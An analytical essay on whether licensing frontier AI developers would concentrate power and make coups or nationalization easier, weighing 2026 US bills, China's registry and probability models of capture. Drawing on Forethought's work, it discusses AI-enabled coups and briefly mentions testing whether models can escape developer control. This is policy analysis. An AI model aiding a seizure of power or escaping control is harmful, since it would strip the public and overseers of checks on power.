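# Fewer Licensed AI Developers and the Risk of Coups and Nationalization

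## What licensing, capture and nationalization mean in this dispute

AI licensing is a proposal to require companies to get a government's permission before they train or release the most capable artificial intelligence models. Supporters compare it with the licensing of aircraft, drugs, power plants and banks. Some critics answer that it would leave the strongest AI with a few firms, and that a president, a chief executive or a small group of insiders could take control of a few firms more easily than of many. They particularly fear a coup or a government takeover of the industry. People often mention these two outcomes together, although they differ a good deal.

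### The terms

A *frontier developer* is an organization that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A regulator would need a more precise definition. In October 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared definitions based on the state of the art with definitions based on the level of risk. A risk-based definition will in time cover models far behind the leaders, so more firms will need a license, whereas a definition based on the state of the art keeps the number small.

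*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and change its behavior with further training. Meta let outsiders download the weights of its LLaMA models. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself and sold access through services such as ChatGPT, where a customer sends in text and gets text back.

A *license* is official permission that a developer must hold before it may train, use or release a covered model. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, wrote in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), an essay for the Brookings Institution, that every license keeps others out and puts duties on the holder. England's Ale Houses Act of 1552 did both for pubs. In Wheeler's experience, broadcasters weakened their duties over the years but kept their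 protection from competitors, and they turned the resulting wealth into political influence. An approval process can also bind companies that no statute requires to seek approval. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner, describes this situation in the United States.

*Capture* means gaining effective control of a developer's most capable systems, lawfully or not, despite the checks meant to limit that control. It does not require a break-in. For example, a chief executive might persuade a few engineers to hand over an unrestricted copy of the newest model and hide this from the board. A security agency might use an emergency order to run the model for purposes that the legislature had forbidden. This differs from "regulatory capture", a phrase also common in this debate, which means that an industry bends its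 regulator to its own interests.

A *coup* is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group, which may include people already in office. For example, Alberto Fujimori, elected president of Peru in 1990, closed Congress and suspended the constitution in April 1992 with the army's support.

*Nationalization* is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 1945 manifesto to take over the coal mines, won the election by a landslide, passed the law in 1946 and compensated the owners. Even someone who thinks this was poor economics can find nothing illegitimate in it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders sought significant federal control of AI, also through legislation, with a bill that Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence for American Technology Leadership* (2026). Nationalization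 can therefore be lawful and popular, whereas a coup is illegitimate by definition, even if a friendly court approves it afterwards.

*Soft nationalization* is state control over a private company's important decisions without a transfer of ownership. Adam Thierer (2026) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives an example in a June essay against AI nationalization. The Trump administration used its special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, which remained privately owned. Thierer uses "soft" more loosely, for equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. Some of those would give the state money but no control over decisions, while the 50 percent stake that Sanders has proposed would come close to full nationalization.

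These categories overlap only in part. A state-owned AI laboratory that answers to a legislature, courts and auditors has been nationalized but not captured. If a president takes control of it to escape oversight by those bodies, that is capture, and perhaps the start of a coup.

### Where the dispute began

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He then proposed safety standards and independent audits. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where to set the threshold for licensing, Altman said one based on computing power would be easiest to apply, but he preferred one based on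 capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents. He also wanted lighter rules for smaller companies and open-source projects.

The other witnesses agreed less than people later remembered. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, supported an agency and a safety review similar to the one for drugs. He also warned of technocracy combined with oligarchy, and of rules so burdensome that only big companies could follow them. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. By July, as Axios reported, Microsoft had published a blueprint for licensing "highly capable" models and Senator Josh Hawley had included licensing in his own framework, while Google and IBM wanted existing agencies to regulate AI.

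That same month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea most fully. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, a released model is hard to keep from misuse, and models spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement. It presented licensing as one option for enforcement, warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate.

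There are two kinds of proposed license. With a deployment license, a developer would have to show that a model met the required standards before releasing it widely, much as a drug company does before selling a drug. A development license would apply before training, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and companies use new models internally long before customers see them. A regulator could make protection against theft a condition of the development license.

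Anderljung and colleagues also raised many of the objections to their own position. They warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse the authority to restrict AI. They called for competition enforcement, support for smaller firms and institutional checks on the regulator, but left the design of those checks to later work.

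### The critics' case

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thought that these concessions did not go nearly far enough. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from the premise that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can't be made both useful and incapable of harm. A regulator who insists on assurance that a model is safe must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and let people use it only through a narrow, supervised service. The company's staff still have the full model, and they can retrain it, study its internals, use it without the safeguards and put it to work on building a better one. If AI becomes enormously powerful, that difference in access becomes a difference in power between a few companies and everyone else, including governments.

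Howard expected ambitious people to seek access to the models. Some would train their own, at a cost he put at around $100 million in 2023. Others would steal weights through bribery or blackmail. The rest would work their way into senior posts at the companies that hold the models, or at the government departments that decide who may hold them. He thought a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, which would give people a reason to capture it. He concluded that the rest of society would lack the means to protect itself.

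The fear of capture assumes that licensing would work fairly well, at least for a while. Howard did not reconcile this with his argument that controlling models is hopeless because weights are so easy to copy and thousands of companies can afford to train. His list of future "haves" includes governments, organized crime and anyone who downloads a leaked copy. That world would have many dangers, but one person would be unlikely to have exclusive control of the best AI.

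The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a related case for three years, and it has changed over that time. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued first that enforcement would fail. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. They also argued that, to the extent that licensing did work, only a handful of companies could build the best models. They listed five harms that would result, none of them a coup: a security flaw in one model would expose every application built on it, employers using the same model would all reject the same applicant, a few firms would set the bounds of acceptable speech, chatbots would sway opinion on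 a massive scale, and the companies would dominate their regulators.

Nor does it appear in their later argument about "single points of failure", although the phrase could suggest it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats licenses as one form of nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's model for the danger was the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers shared the same flaws. They also feared that a society relying on keeping AI scarce would be brittle, because it would be badly prepared when somebody leaked the weights. Applying their argument to a political takeover means moving from an accident that affects everyone at once to a person who deliberately seizes the one thing everyone depends on. That extension is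 plausible, but they did not make it.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint and could fail if one technical advance made training cheap. Governments that tried to maintain it would need ever stronger powers, including licensing regimes with continuing authority over which models companies may release. They expected such powers to become permanent because AI will not be the last technology with dangerous uses.

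Thierer instead focuses on nationalization, and treats licensing as one of the tools a nationalizing government would use. He argues that central control makes firms compete for officials' favor, and cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate US airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform the board, concluded that the industry had captured it so thoroughly that only abolition would help. Thierer sees many competing models and sources of knowledge as a safeguard against concentrated power. His most relevant example for this dispute is that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over comedians' jokes about President Trump. An official who can withdraw a company's permission to operate has leverage over it even if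 the government owns no shares in it. This supports a worry about soft nationalization much more than a worry about coups.

### Four links and three replies

Put together, these arguments form a chain:

1. Licensing reduces the number of frontier developers.
2. A smaller number of developers is easier to capture.
3. Whoever captures a developer gains decisive power, enough to override the other institutions of the state.
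4. Nobody left outside has the means to resist.

Howard comes closest to asserting all four links. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the first and say little about the third, which the research organization Forethought later took up in a report on AI-enabled coups. Each link holds only if the ones before it do, so someone who gives each a 70 percent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, should give all four together about a 24 percent chance.

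Nationalization can happen without the entire chain that a coup requires. A government needs legal authority or leverage to buy or direct an AI company, and having fewer companies to deal with may make this easier. But the company's models don't have to be decisive, and its rivals can still exist. A critic could therefore be right about the risk of state control even if they are wrong about coups.

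Those who favor a small number of developers make three claims in reply. The first is that fewer sites are easier to secure. Every additional company that stores dangerous weights gives thieves another building, network and set of employees to target, and a development license could require strong protection at each site. This kind of security works best against outsiders and does less against the chief executive from the earlier example, who has authorized access to the building.

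The second claim is that fewer sites are easier to inspect. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration at the 2023 hearing, Altman said it had both benefits and danger, and named as a benefit that there would be fewer companies to watch carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor grant, at least to readers who expect superintelligence, that governments can monitor a handful of actors. The claim is strongest when the feared culprit is a company insider. It is weaker when the government itself wants control, because the inspectors may be working for it.

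The third claim is that fewer developers are less likely to race. A company that delays a model for three months of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, so having fewer rivals should ease the pressure to skip tests. It should also ease the pressure to drop slow internal safeguards, such as a rule that nobody may change a model alone. But two closely matched companies can race as hard as ten, so whether the claim holds depends on how far apart the leaders are as well as how many there are.

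## How a license changes the number of developers

None of the AI bills now before Congress, as their sponsors and the press describe them, would set a maximum number of developers. A licensing requirement can still reduce the number. Some companies will decide that complying costs too much, and officials may deny licenses to others. A company that lets the public download its models may also face conditions that it can't meet, however much it spends.

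### Cost, refusal and impossible conditions

Fixed compliance costs, which are roughly the same whatever a company's size, fall hardest on small developers. Suppose a license requires testing, security staff and legal work costing $50 million a year. A large developer with a $10 billion annual budget would hardly notice spending 0.5 percent of it on compliance, but the same $50 million is half of a $100 million budget and would probably put the smaller company out of business. If the license instead cost every developer 0.5 percent of its budget, the smaller company would pay only $500,000.

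Legislators know about this problem and usually respond with exemptions. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, sorts developers into tiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must publish a report on its risks when deploying it and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must also permanently retain an outside assessor. The office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, presented the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape.

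The hypothetical $50 million a year would be 15 percent of a developer's spending at the bottom of the middle tier and 1.5 percent at the bottom of the top tier, although an audit and a published framework should cost much less. Under the revenue test, a laboratory that raised $5 billion, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. This would help new entrants, but it would also leave a rich and secretive one lightly supervised.

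A developer that can afford to comply can still be refused a license. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Thierer cites as a regulator captured by the airlines, admitted no new trunk carrier (its term for the major scheduled airlines) between 1938 and deregulation in 1978. Delay can also keep a startup out. To take another invented figure, a startup that spends $100 million a month would spend $600 million during a six-month review, twelve times the yearly compliance cost in the earlier example. Google could cover its expenses with advertising revenue during the same wait.

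How much this matters depends on how tightly the law limits the official. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one would last 90 days and need a new finding for each renewal. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, the developer could go to federal court, and Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. The approval system that the Trump administration already runs without a statute is much looser. Conner pointed out in October that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, and a newcomer could not budget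 for complying with it.

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall them after finding a flaw, monitor how people use them, or stop anyone from training away the safeguards. A license that requires any of these abilities rules out publication, whether the developer is Meta or a university. The developer could probably survive by keeping the model on its own servers and selling access. The number of developers would then stay the same, but fewer people would hold a copy, and Howard's concern was who holds the full model. Companies that build products on other people's published weights would be worse off, since many could not afford to train a substitute.

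The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not go this far. It treats the release of weights as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new risk assessment, and it requires developers to protect only nonpublic weights against theft. But it may still cover some smaller companies, because the 10²⁶ threshold counts the computing used in the original training run. A startup that fine-tunes a very large downloaded model could arguably become a frontier developer itself, though with only the lowest tier's duties.

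### Who is at the frontier already

Stan (2026) recounted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. Three is a fair count of the leaders in late 2026. A looser count of companies near the frontier would add xAI and Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, for a total of eight. An American license could apply to the Chinese developers only through their business in America.

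This list is short largely because AI development is expensive, not because of any licensing statute. Howard's figure for training a model in 2023 was $100 million. In 2026, the FRONTIER Act's drafters set the threshold for their top tier at $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes security, evaluation and failed experiments as well as the final training run. Still, very few companies can spend on that scale, with or without a license.

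With compliance costs, a company that needs $10 billion over three years for a serious attempt at the frontier would need $10.15 billion, and investors willing to supply the first amount will rarely balk at the second. Fixed costs would therefore remove few, if any, of the companies that would otherwise have reached the frontier. They would do more damage to companies with budgets in the tens or hundreds of millions. That would reduce competition, and perhaps the supply of future challengers, but the argument about coups depends on a license reducing the number of companies at the frontier.

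Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups lists forces that increase the number of developers and forces that reduce it. Rising development costs drive companies out. But catching up is easier than leading, because a follower knows which approaches worked, can hire people who worked on them and can buy better chips for the same money. Being the first to reach a level of performance has become more expensive, but matching it later quickly gets cheaper, as with the image classifier that Narayanan and Kapoor cited.

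A license could widen or narrow the gap between the leading developers and their followers. If it requires the leaders to protect their research methods as well as their weights, followers will have to rediscover more for themselves, and fewer will keep up. If a regulator instead delays the release of the leader's new model by six months while everyone else continues training, followers will start to catch up. But if the leader can still use that model internally to automate research on its next one, the delay would do little to help its rivals.

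Licensing could affect the number of leading developers most through refusals. If there were three leaders and the regulator refused one a license, their number would fall by a third because of licensing, not training costs. A licensing system with exemptions for small companies, narrow grounds for refusal and a right of appeal to the courts would probably add little to existing concentration, but one that gave the regulator open-ended discretion could add a lot.

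### What the bills before Congress would require

People use "licensing" to mean at least three arrangements. A government can license developers, who then need permission to do a certain kind of work. It can approve models one at a time, so a company may have one model approved and the next refused. Or it can license the auditors who check developers, while developers need no permission. Only the first directly controls who may do the work.

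| Bill | What needs permission | Developers covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nothing before training or release; outside assessors need a license | Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for large spenders | Commerce Department, through temporary emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models | Developers of advanced models | New Commerce Department regulator, using outside verifiers |
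| SAFE AI Act, draft | Internal or external deployment, which must follow government testing | Frontier developers | Government evaluators; the commerce secretary can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Release of each advanced model | Developers of advanced models | New Commerce Department regulator, using outside verifiers |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI; superintelligence is forbidden outright | Any developer whose work meets the secretary's definition of "advanced" | Secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

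Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). In September he had argued, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer, call the act a full licensing regime that would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. The act would require a license to release a model. A company that failed to get approval would still be a developer and keep its staff, computers and unreleased model, but it would have nothing new to sell. A company whose revenue all comes from AI would feel this sooner than one with another source of income.

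The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, describes the power to stop a model as targeted at serious and immediate dangers. Hashim and colleagues read the later draft as the strongest of the three bills they compare. Models would have to meet federal safety standards before a company used them, even internally, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As written, this is a power to object, whereas MONITOR would require the regulator's approval. The difference may be small in practice if no company dares to deploy a model before the evaluators have finished.

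Staffing could limit the number of developers. Placing evaluators in three companies is manageable, but placing them in thirty is much harder, so an agency short of experts would have some reason to prefer a small industry. The draft also holds developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company that sells access to its model can watch for such actions and switch the model off, but a company that publishes the weights can't do this for copies that strangers run. If the liability extended to those copies, publishing weights might become too risky for anyone with assets to lose.

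The same draft would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources used to develop them. If the limits held back the leaders while others caught up, the number of companies at the frontier could increase. A single maximum growth rate for all companies would have the opposite effect, because a follower can't catch up if it can't improve faster than the leader. Most of the bill's measures would start after 18 months, but the secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, so for more than a year officials could halt models with few of the standards in place.

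The FRONTIER Act had more bipartisan support at the start. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July version. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, and Representative Scott Peters praised it for avoiding a different set of rules in each state. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do SAFE and MONITOR. Each additional set of state rules adds a fixed compliance cost, which large companies can spread over more revenue. Many supporters of AI safety still wanted states to keep this power so that a weak federal regulator would not be the only one.

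A shortage of auditors can delay developers even when no one has refused them permission. Under the July bill, an outside verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. These rules are sensible, but they will not attract many applicants, because many AI safety experts work for AI companies or depend on their money. Congress's auditors would report on the market for verifiers every year. A shortage would be tolerable under the July bill, because developers could release a model without a verifier's approval. MONITOR requires approval and also relies on outside verifiers, so waiting for a verifier could delay permission to sell. Demand for auditors will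 rise whatever Congress does, because the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, comes closest to licensing developers. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI. The secretary of a new department would define "advanced" and could change the threshold as technology changed. Permit holders would have to give the department full access to their data centers and computer systems. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, people who evade the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death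 penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

At first, no companies would be permitted to develop advanced AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, development would pause until the new agency was running and had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, the number of developers would depend largely on the secretary's definition and willingness to grant permits. The secretary would have more discretion than under any of the other bills, so this bill gives critics the strongest grounds to fear that permits would be refused. But the bill also forbids superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This limit would prevent the leading companies from pulling further ahead. If the government enforced it and granted permits freely, more companies might eventually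 share the lead than would without the law, and the technology anyone could seize from them would be less powerful.

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating separately in the Senate but had not published a text by mid-September. In the version Stan described, the government could block certain unsafe models and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, but the negotiators still disagreed over who would run the tests. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to start again in a House and Senate controlled by Democrats.

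### China's approval of hundreds of services

China has required approval for some generative AI services since August 2023, and its market is crowded. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials generally test a service before it opens, so registration works much like a license. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

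The entries on the list are services, and far fewer companies train the models those services run on. A chatbot for a hospital or a bank can be listed even if it runs on another company's model. Cost and chips limit the number of leading Chinese developers, as they do elsewhere. Even so, several strong developers emerged under this system, and DeepSeek and Alibaba published model weights while it was in force. The rules cover services offered to the public but not research, so a company does not need this approval to train a model.

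The tests are also fairly cheap because they mostly check what a model will say. A 2024 technical standard asked companies to assemble at least 2,000 test questions and required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of those on forbidden subjects. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen or escape its developer's control takes much longer and requires scarcer expertise. The Chinese experience is good evidence that compulsory approval does not by itself leave only a handful of companies. It is weaker evidence about an American license with expensive tests for catastrophic risks, and weaker still about one that covers training.

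Every service on the Chinese list depends on the continued goodwill of the same regulator, so hundreds of registrations do not amount to hundreds of independent companies. Having many developers may be some protection against an ambitious chief executive, but much less against the government that decides whether they can operate.

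## How the number of developers changes the odds of capture

Whether ten developers are safer than three depends on how many of them a plotter needs to control. If one powerful model is enough to help plan a coup, having more developers makes it easier to find a badly run one to exploit. But a plotter may need to control every developer, because any independent one might expose or resist the plot, and that is easier when there are few. Critics of licensing mostly worry about having too few developers, while people concerned about stolen weights mostly worry about having too many, and both can be right.

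### One developer, all of them, or the leader

Suppose there are n developers and each has a probability p of being captured over some period, independently of the others. The chance that none is captured is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that all of them are captured is pⁿ. If only the leading developer's models are good enough for the captor's purpose, the chance that the captor gets them is p, regardless of n.

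Nobody has measured p, the chance that a given developer is captured, so this example assumes 5 percent for each developer, independent of the others. The chance that at least one is captured is 14.3 percent with three developers and 40.1 percent with ten. The chance that all three are captured is 0.0125 percent, or one in 8,000. If the captor needed any two of the three, the chance would be 0.7 percent.

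On the first of these measures, three developers could each be about three times as vulnerable, at 15.7 percent, and still do no worse than ten. Howard expected scarce models to attract ambitious people, and if they do, licensing could eliminate this margin. If everyone who would have tried to capture one of ten companies targets the remaining three instead, each faces 3.3 times as many attempts, and its risk rises to exactly 15.7 percent. Having fewer targets reduces the risk only if some of the attackers give up or the targets become harder to capture.

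Risk accumulates over years as it does across developers. One developer with a 5 percent risk of capture each year has a 40.1 percent chance of being captured within ten years, the same as ten developers that each run that risk for one year. A policy that removes nine of ten developers therefore deserves little credit if it leaves the last one in charge for a decade.

Real developers also differ in how easy they are to capture, and a captor can choose among them. If nine careful companies each carry a 2 percent risk and a careless one carries a 20 percent risk, a conspirator who gets only one attempt will pick the careless company and have a 20 percent chance of success. Closing the nine careful companies would not change this, while closing the careless one would cut the risk to 2 percent. A license that keeps out the companies with the worst safeguards could therefore greatly reduce the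 risk from such a person, but one that keeps out the companies with the smallest legal budgets might not reduce it at all.

The leader's probability of capture, p, matters most when one company has a capability that nobody else can match. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave selected organizations early access to a model with much better hacking abilities so they could strengthen their defenses. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a useful precedent but objects that it let a few private actors decide who could prepare. While such a lead lasts, the number of companies behind the leader doesn't affect how vulnerable the leader is.

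Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. By analogy, a captor might need to capture only one developer and keep the others from intervening, which is harder than just capturing one but much easier than capturing all of them. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher with a sole frontier project, but still serious with several.

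Policy also partly determines how many developers a captor needs to control. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from multiple providers. If one company supplies the software for all of an army's drones, a captor might need to control only that company. If three companies each supply a third, someone who captures one of them still faces the other two-thirds of the drones. A defense ministry can split its purchases this way without licensing anyone, but it needs three suppliers that are good enough.

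### A cause that reaches every developer

The one-in-8,000 figure comes from multiplying three 5 percent chances together, which is valid only if the captures are independent. With ten developers, the same calculation gives about one in ten trillion. That number isn't credible, because a single event that led to the capture of all ten would be far more likely than ten independent captures.

Such an event is a common cause, and its probability is c. If it happens, every developer is captured. Otherwise, all n developers are captured only by coincidence, as before, with probability pⁿ. The total probability that all are captured is therefore c + (1 − c)pⁿ. The table shows the results with p still at 5 percent.

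| What the captor needs | One developer | Two | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 40.1% |
| The leader | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All, captured independently | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| All, with a 2% common cause | 6.9% | 2.2% | 2.01% | 2.00% |

With a common-cause risk of 2 percent, it hardly matters whether there are three developers or ten. Most of the reduction in risk comes from adding a second developer, and a third adds a little. These figures give much more reason to worry about merging everything into one national project than about going from ten companies to three. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should centralize the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Forethought found it very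 unclear whether this would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

A government with authority over every developer is the most important example of a common cause. A thief has to break into each company separately, and success at one does little to help with the next, whereas a government can send all of them the same order. The same courts will hear the companies' objections under the same statutes, and the same legislature will decide whether to protest. If the first company to sue loses, the others will have lost most of their case too.

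The resemblance isn't perfect, because companies can refuse, and having more of them protects against a government only to the extent that each is able to. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a government tries to take control of all its country's developers, and each developer independently has an 80 percent chance of giving in. If the government tries, the chance that all of them give in is 51 percent with three developers and 11 percent with ten. The overall risk is therefore about 1 percent with three and 0.2 percent with ten. But if each developer is 99 percent likely to give in, the chance that all of them do is 97 percent with three and 90 percent with ten, so the number of developers makes little difference.

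On these assumptions, the powers that come with a license matter far more than the number of companies it removes, at least for a critic of licensing who fears the government. With c at 2 percent, a license that cut the number of developers from ten to three would raise the chance that all of them fall by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A license that left all ten in business but gave officials enough leverage to raise c from 2 to 4 percent would double that chance. Narrow grounds for refusing a license and a quick appeal to an independent court would help by making it easier for a company to say no to officials.

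Things other than a government order can also expose several developers at once. If three companies used the same security software, a hacker who found a flaw in it would have a way into all three. If one agency placed its evaluators inside every company, anyone who took over that agency would have people inside them all. Shared habits can also raise the chance that every developer is captured. Suppose all three developers copy one another's security practices, which are equally likely to be good, with a 1 percent risk of capture, or poor, with a 9 percent risk. Each developer's average risk is still 5 percent, but the chance that all three are captured nearly triples, to 0.037 percent.

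Nuclear security experts had a similar argument after September 11, 2001, when many urged power plants to hire more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could mean less security. Unlike spare pumps, guards are people and affect one another. Each new guard might be working for the terrorists, and each may rely on the others to do the hard work. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no security.

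Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on the subtraction. If each new guard instead makes colleagues 5 percent less effective than they were, the force's overall effectiveness soon approaches 100 percent and stays there. A larger force can also require two people for every critical task. One traitor would be disastrous in a force of five guards facing three attackers but would make little difference in a force of twenty. Bunn noted that no public data showed how strong any of these effects were.

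Ten AI developers might likewise each assume that another will report a competitor's suspicious behavior. But a guard force has a commander who can order its members to work in pairs, whereas nobody has assigned OpenAI to monitor Anthropic.

### The price of silencing every newspaper

Economists have studied capture most carefully in the news business. A corrupt government usually needs to capture all the important outlets, because a single outlet that publishes can inform everybody. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how a government might buy them.

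In Besley and Prat's model, a politician in office is either good or bad. If the politician is bad, there is some chance that the media find proof. The politician can then offer each outlet a private payment to suppress the story. Every outlet that accepts stays silent, and voters learn the truth if at least one refuses. Outlets can hide news but can't invent it. A story brings in a total amount, *a*, in sales and advertising, which the outlets that publish it share equally.

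The politician has to pay each of the seven outlets as if it were the only source of news. If the story is worth $8 million, an outlet that expects the other six to stay silent could publish alone and collect the whole amount. It will therefore refuse anything less, such as an equal share of about $1.1 million, and so will the others.

Besley and Prat also include a transaction cost of bribery, τ, which is the number of dollars the politician spends for every dollar of benefit that reaches an outlet. Silencing n outlets therefore costs nτa. If staying in office is worth r, the politician buys all the outlets when nτa is less than r and otherwise buys none, since any outlet left out would publish. Take invented figures of $100 million for r, 2 for τ and $8 million for a, so that each outlet costs $16 million to silence. The politician would pay $96 million to silence six outlets, but seven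 would cost $112 million, which is more than staying in office is worth, so the press would stay free.

The two economists then let the number of outlets depend on the cost of entering the market, including the cost of official authorizations. This is the closest the model comes to the dispute about AI licensing. If the example also assumes a 50 percent chance that there is a story to find, a sole outlet could expect to earn $4 million. At an entry cost of $500,000, the market supports eight honest outlets, which are too many to buy. If authorizations raise the cost to $800,000, it supports only five, and the politician can afford to silence them. An official could thus capture the press with a rule that doesn't regulate what it publishes.

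A captured market can still have many outlets. In this example six would open, one more than honest reporting could support, because an outlet that expects a bribe doesn't expect to share its income with rivals. Besley and Prat also considered outlets that spend different amounts on reporters. The politician pays only the better ones, because they might find something. For AI, this suggests counting the developers that could detect or resist a captured rival, rather than all license holders.

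In Besley and Prat's model, the odds of capture depend on who owns the firms as well as how many there are. The transaction cost is low when a government has many easy ways to do an owner a favor. Their example is the carmaker Fiat, whose group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers until 2003. The group could gain from limits on Asian car imports, subsidies for new cars and spending on roads. By the same reasoning, a government has more ways to reward or threaten Google, which has advertising, phone and cloud businesses, than a company that sells only AI models.

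Besley and Prat compared these predictions with data from 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75 percent of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse, at 3.5 against 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. The gap in years in office was larger between countries with high and low state ownership of newspapers, at 12.4 against 5.2. These comparisons are consistent with the model but, as Besley and Prat stress, they don't establish cause and effect. Causation could also run the other way, since leaders who stay in office longer have more time to drive independent newspapers out of business.

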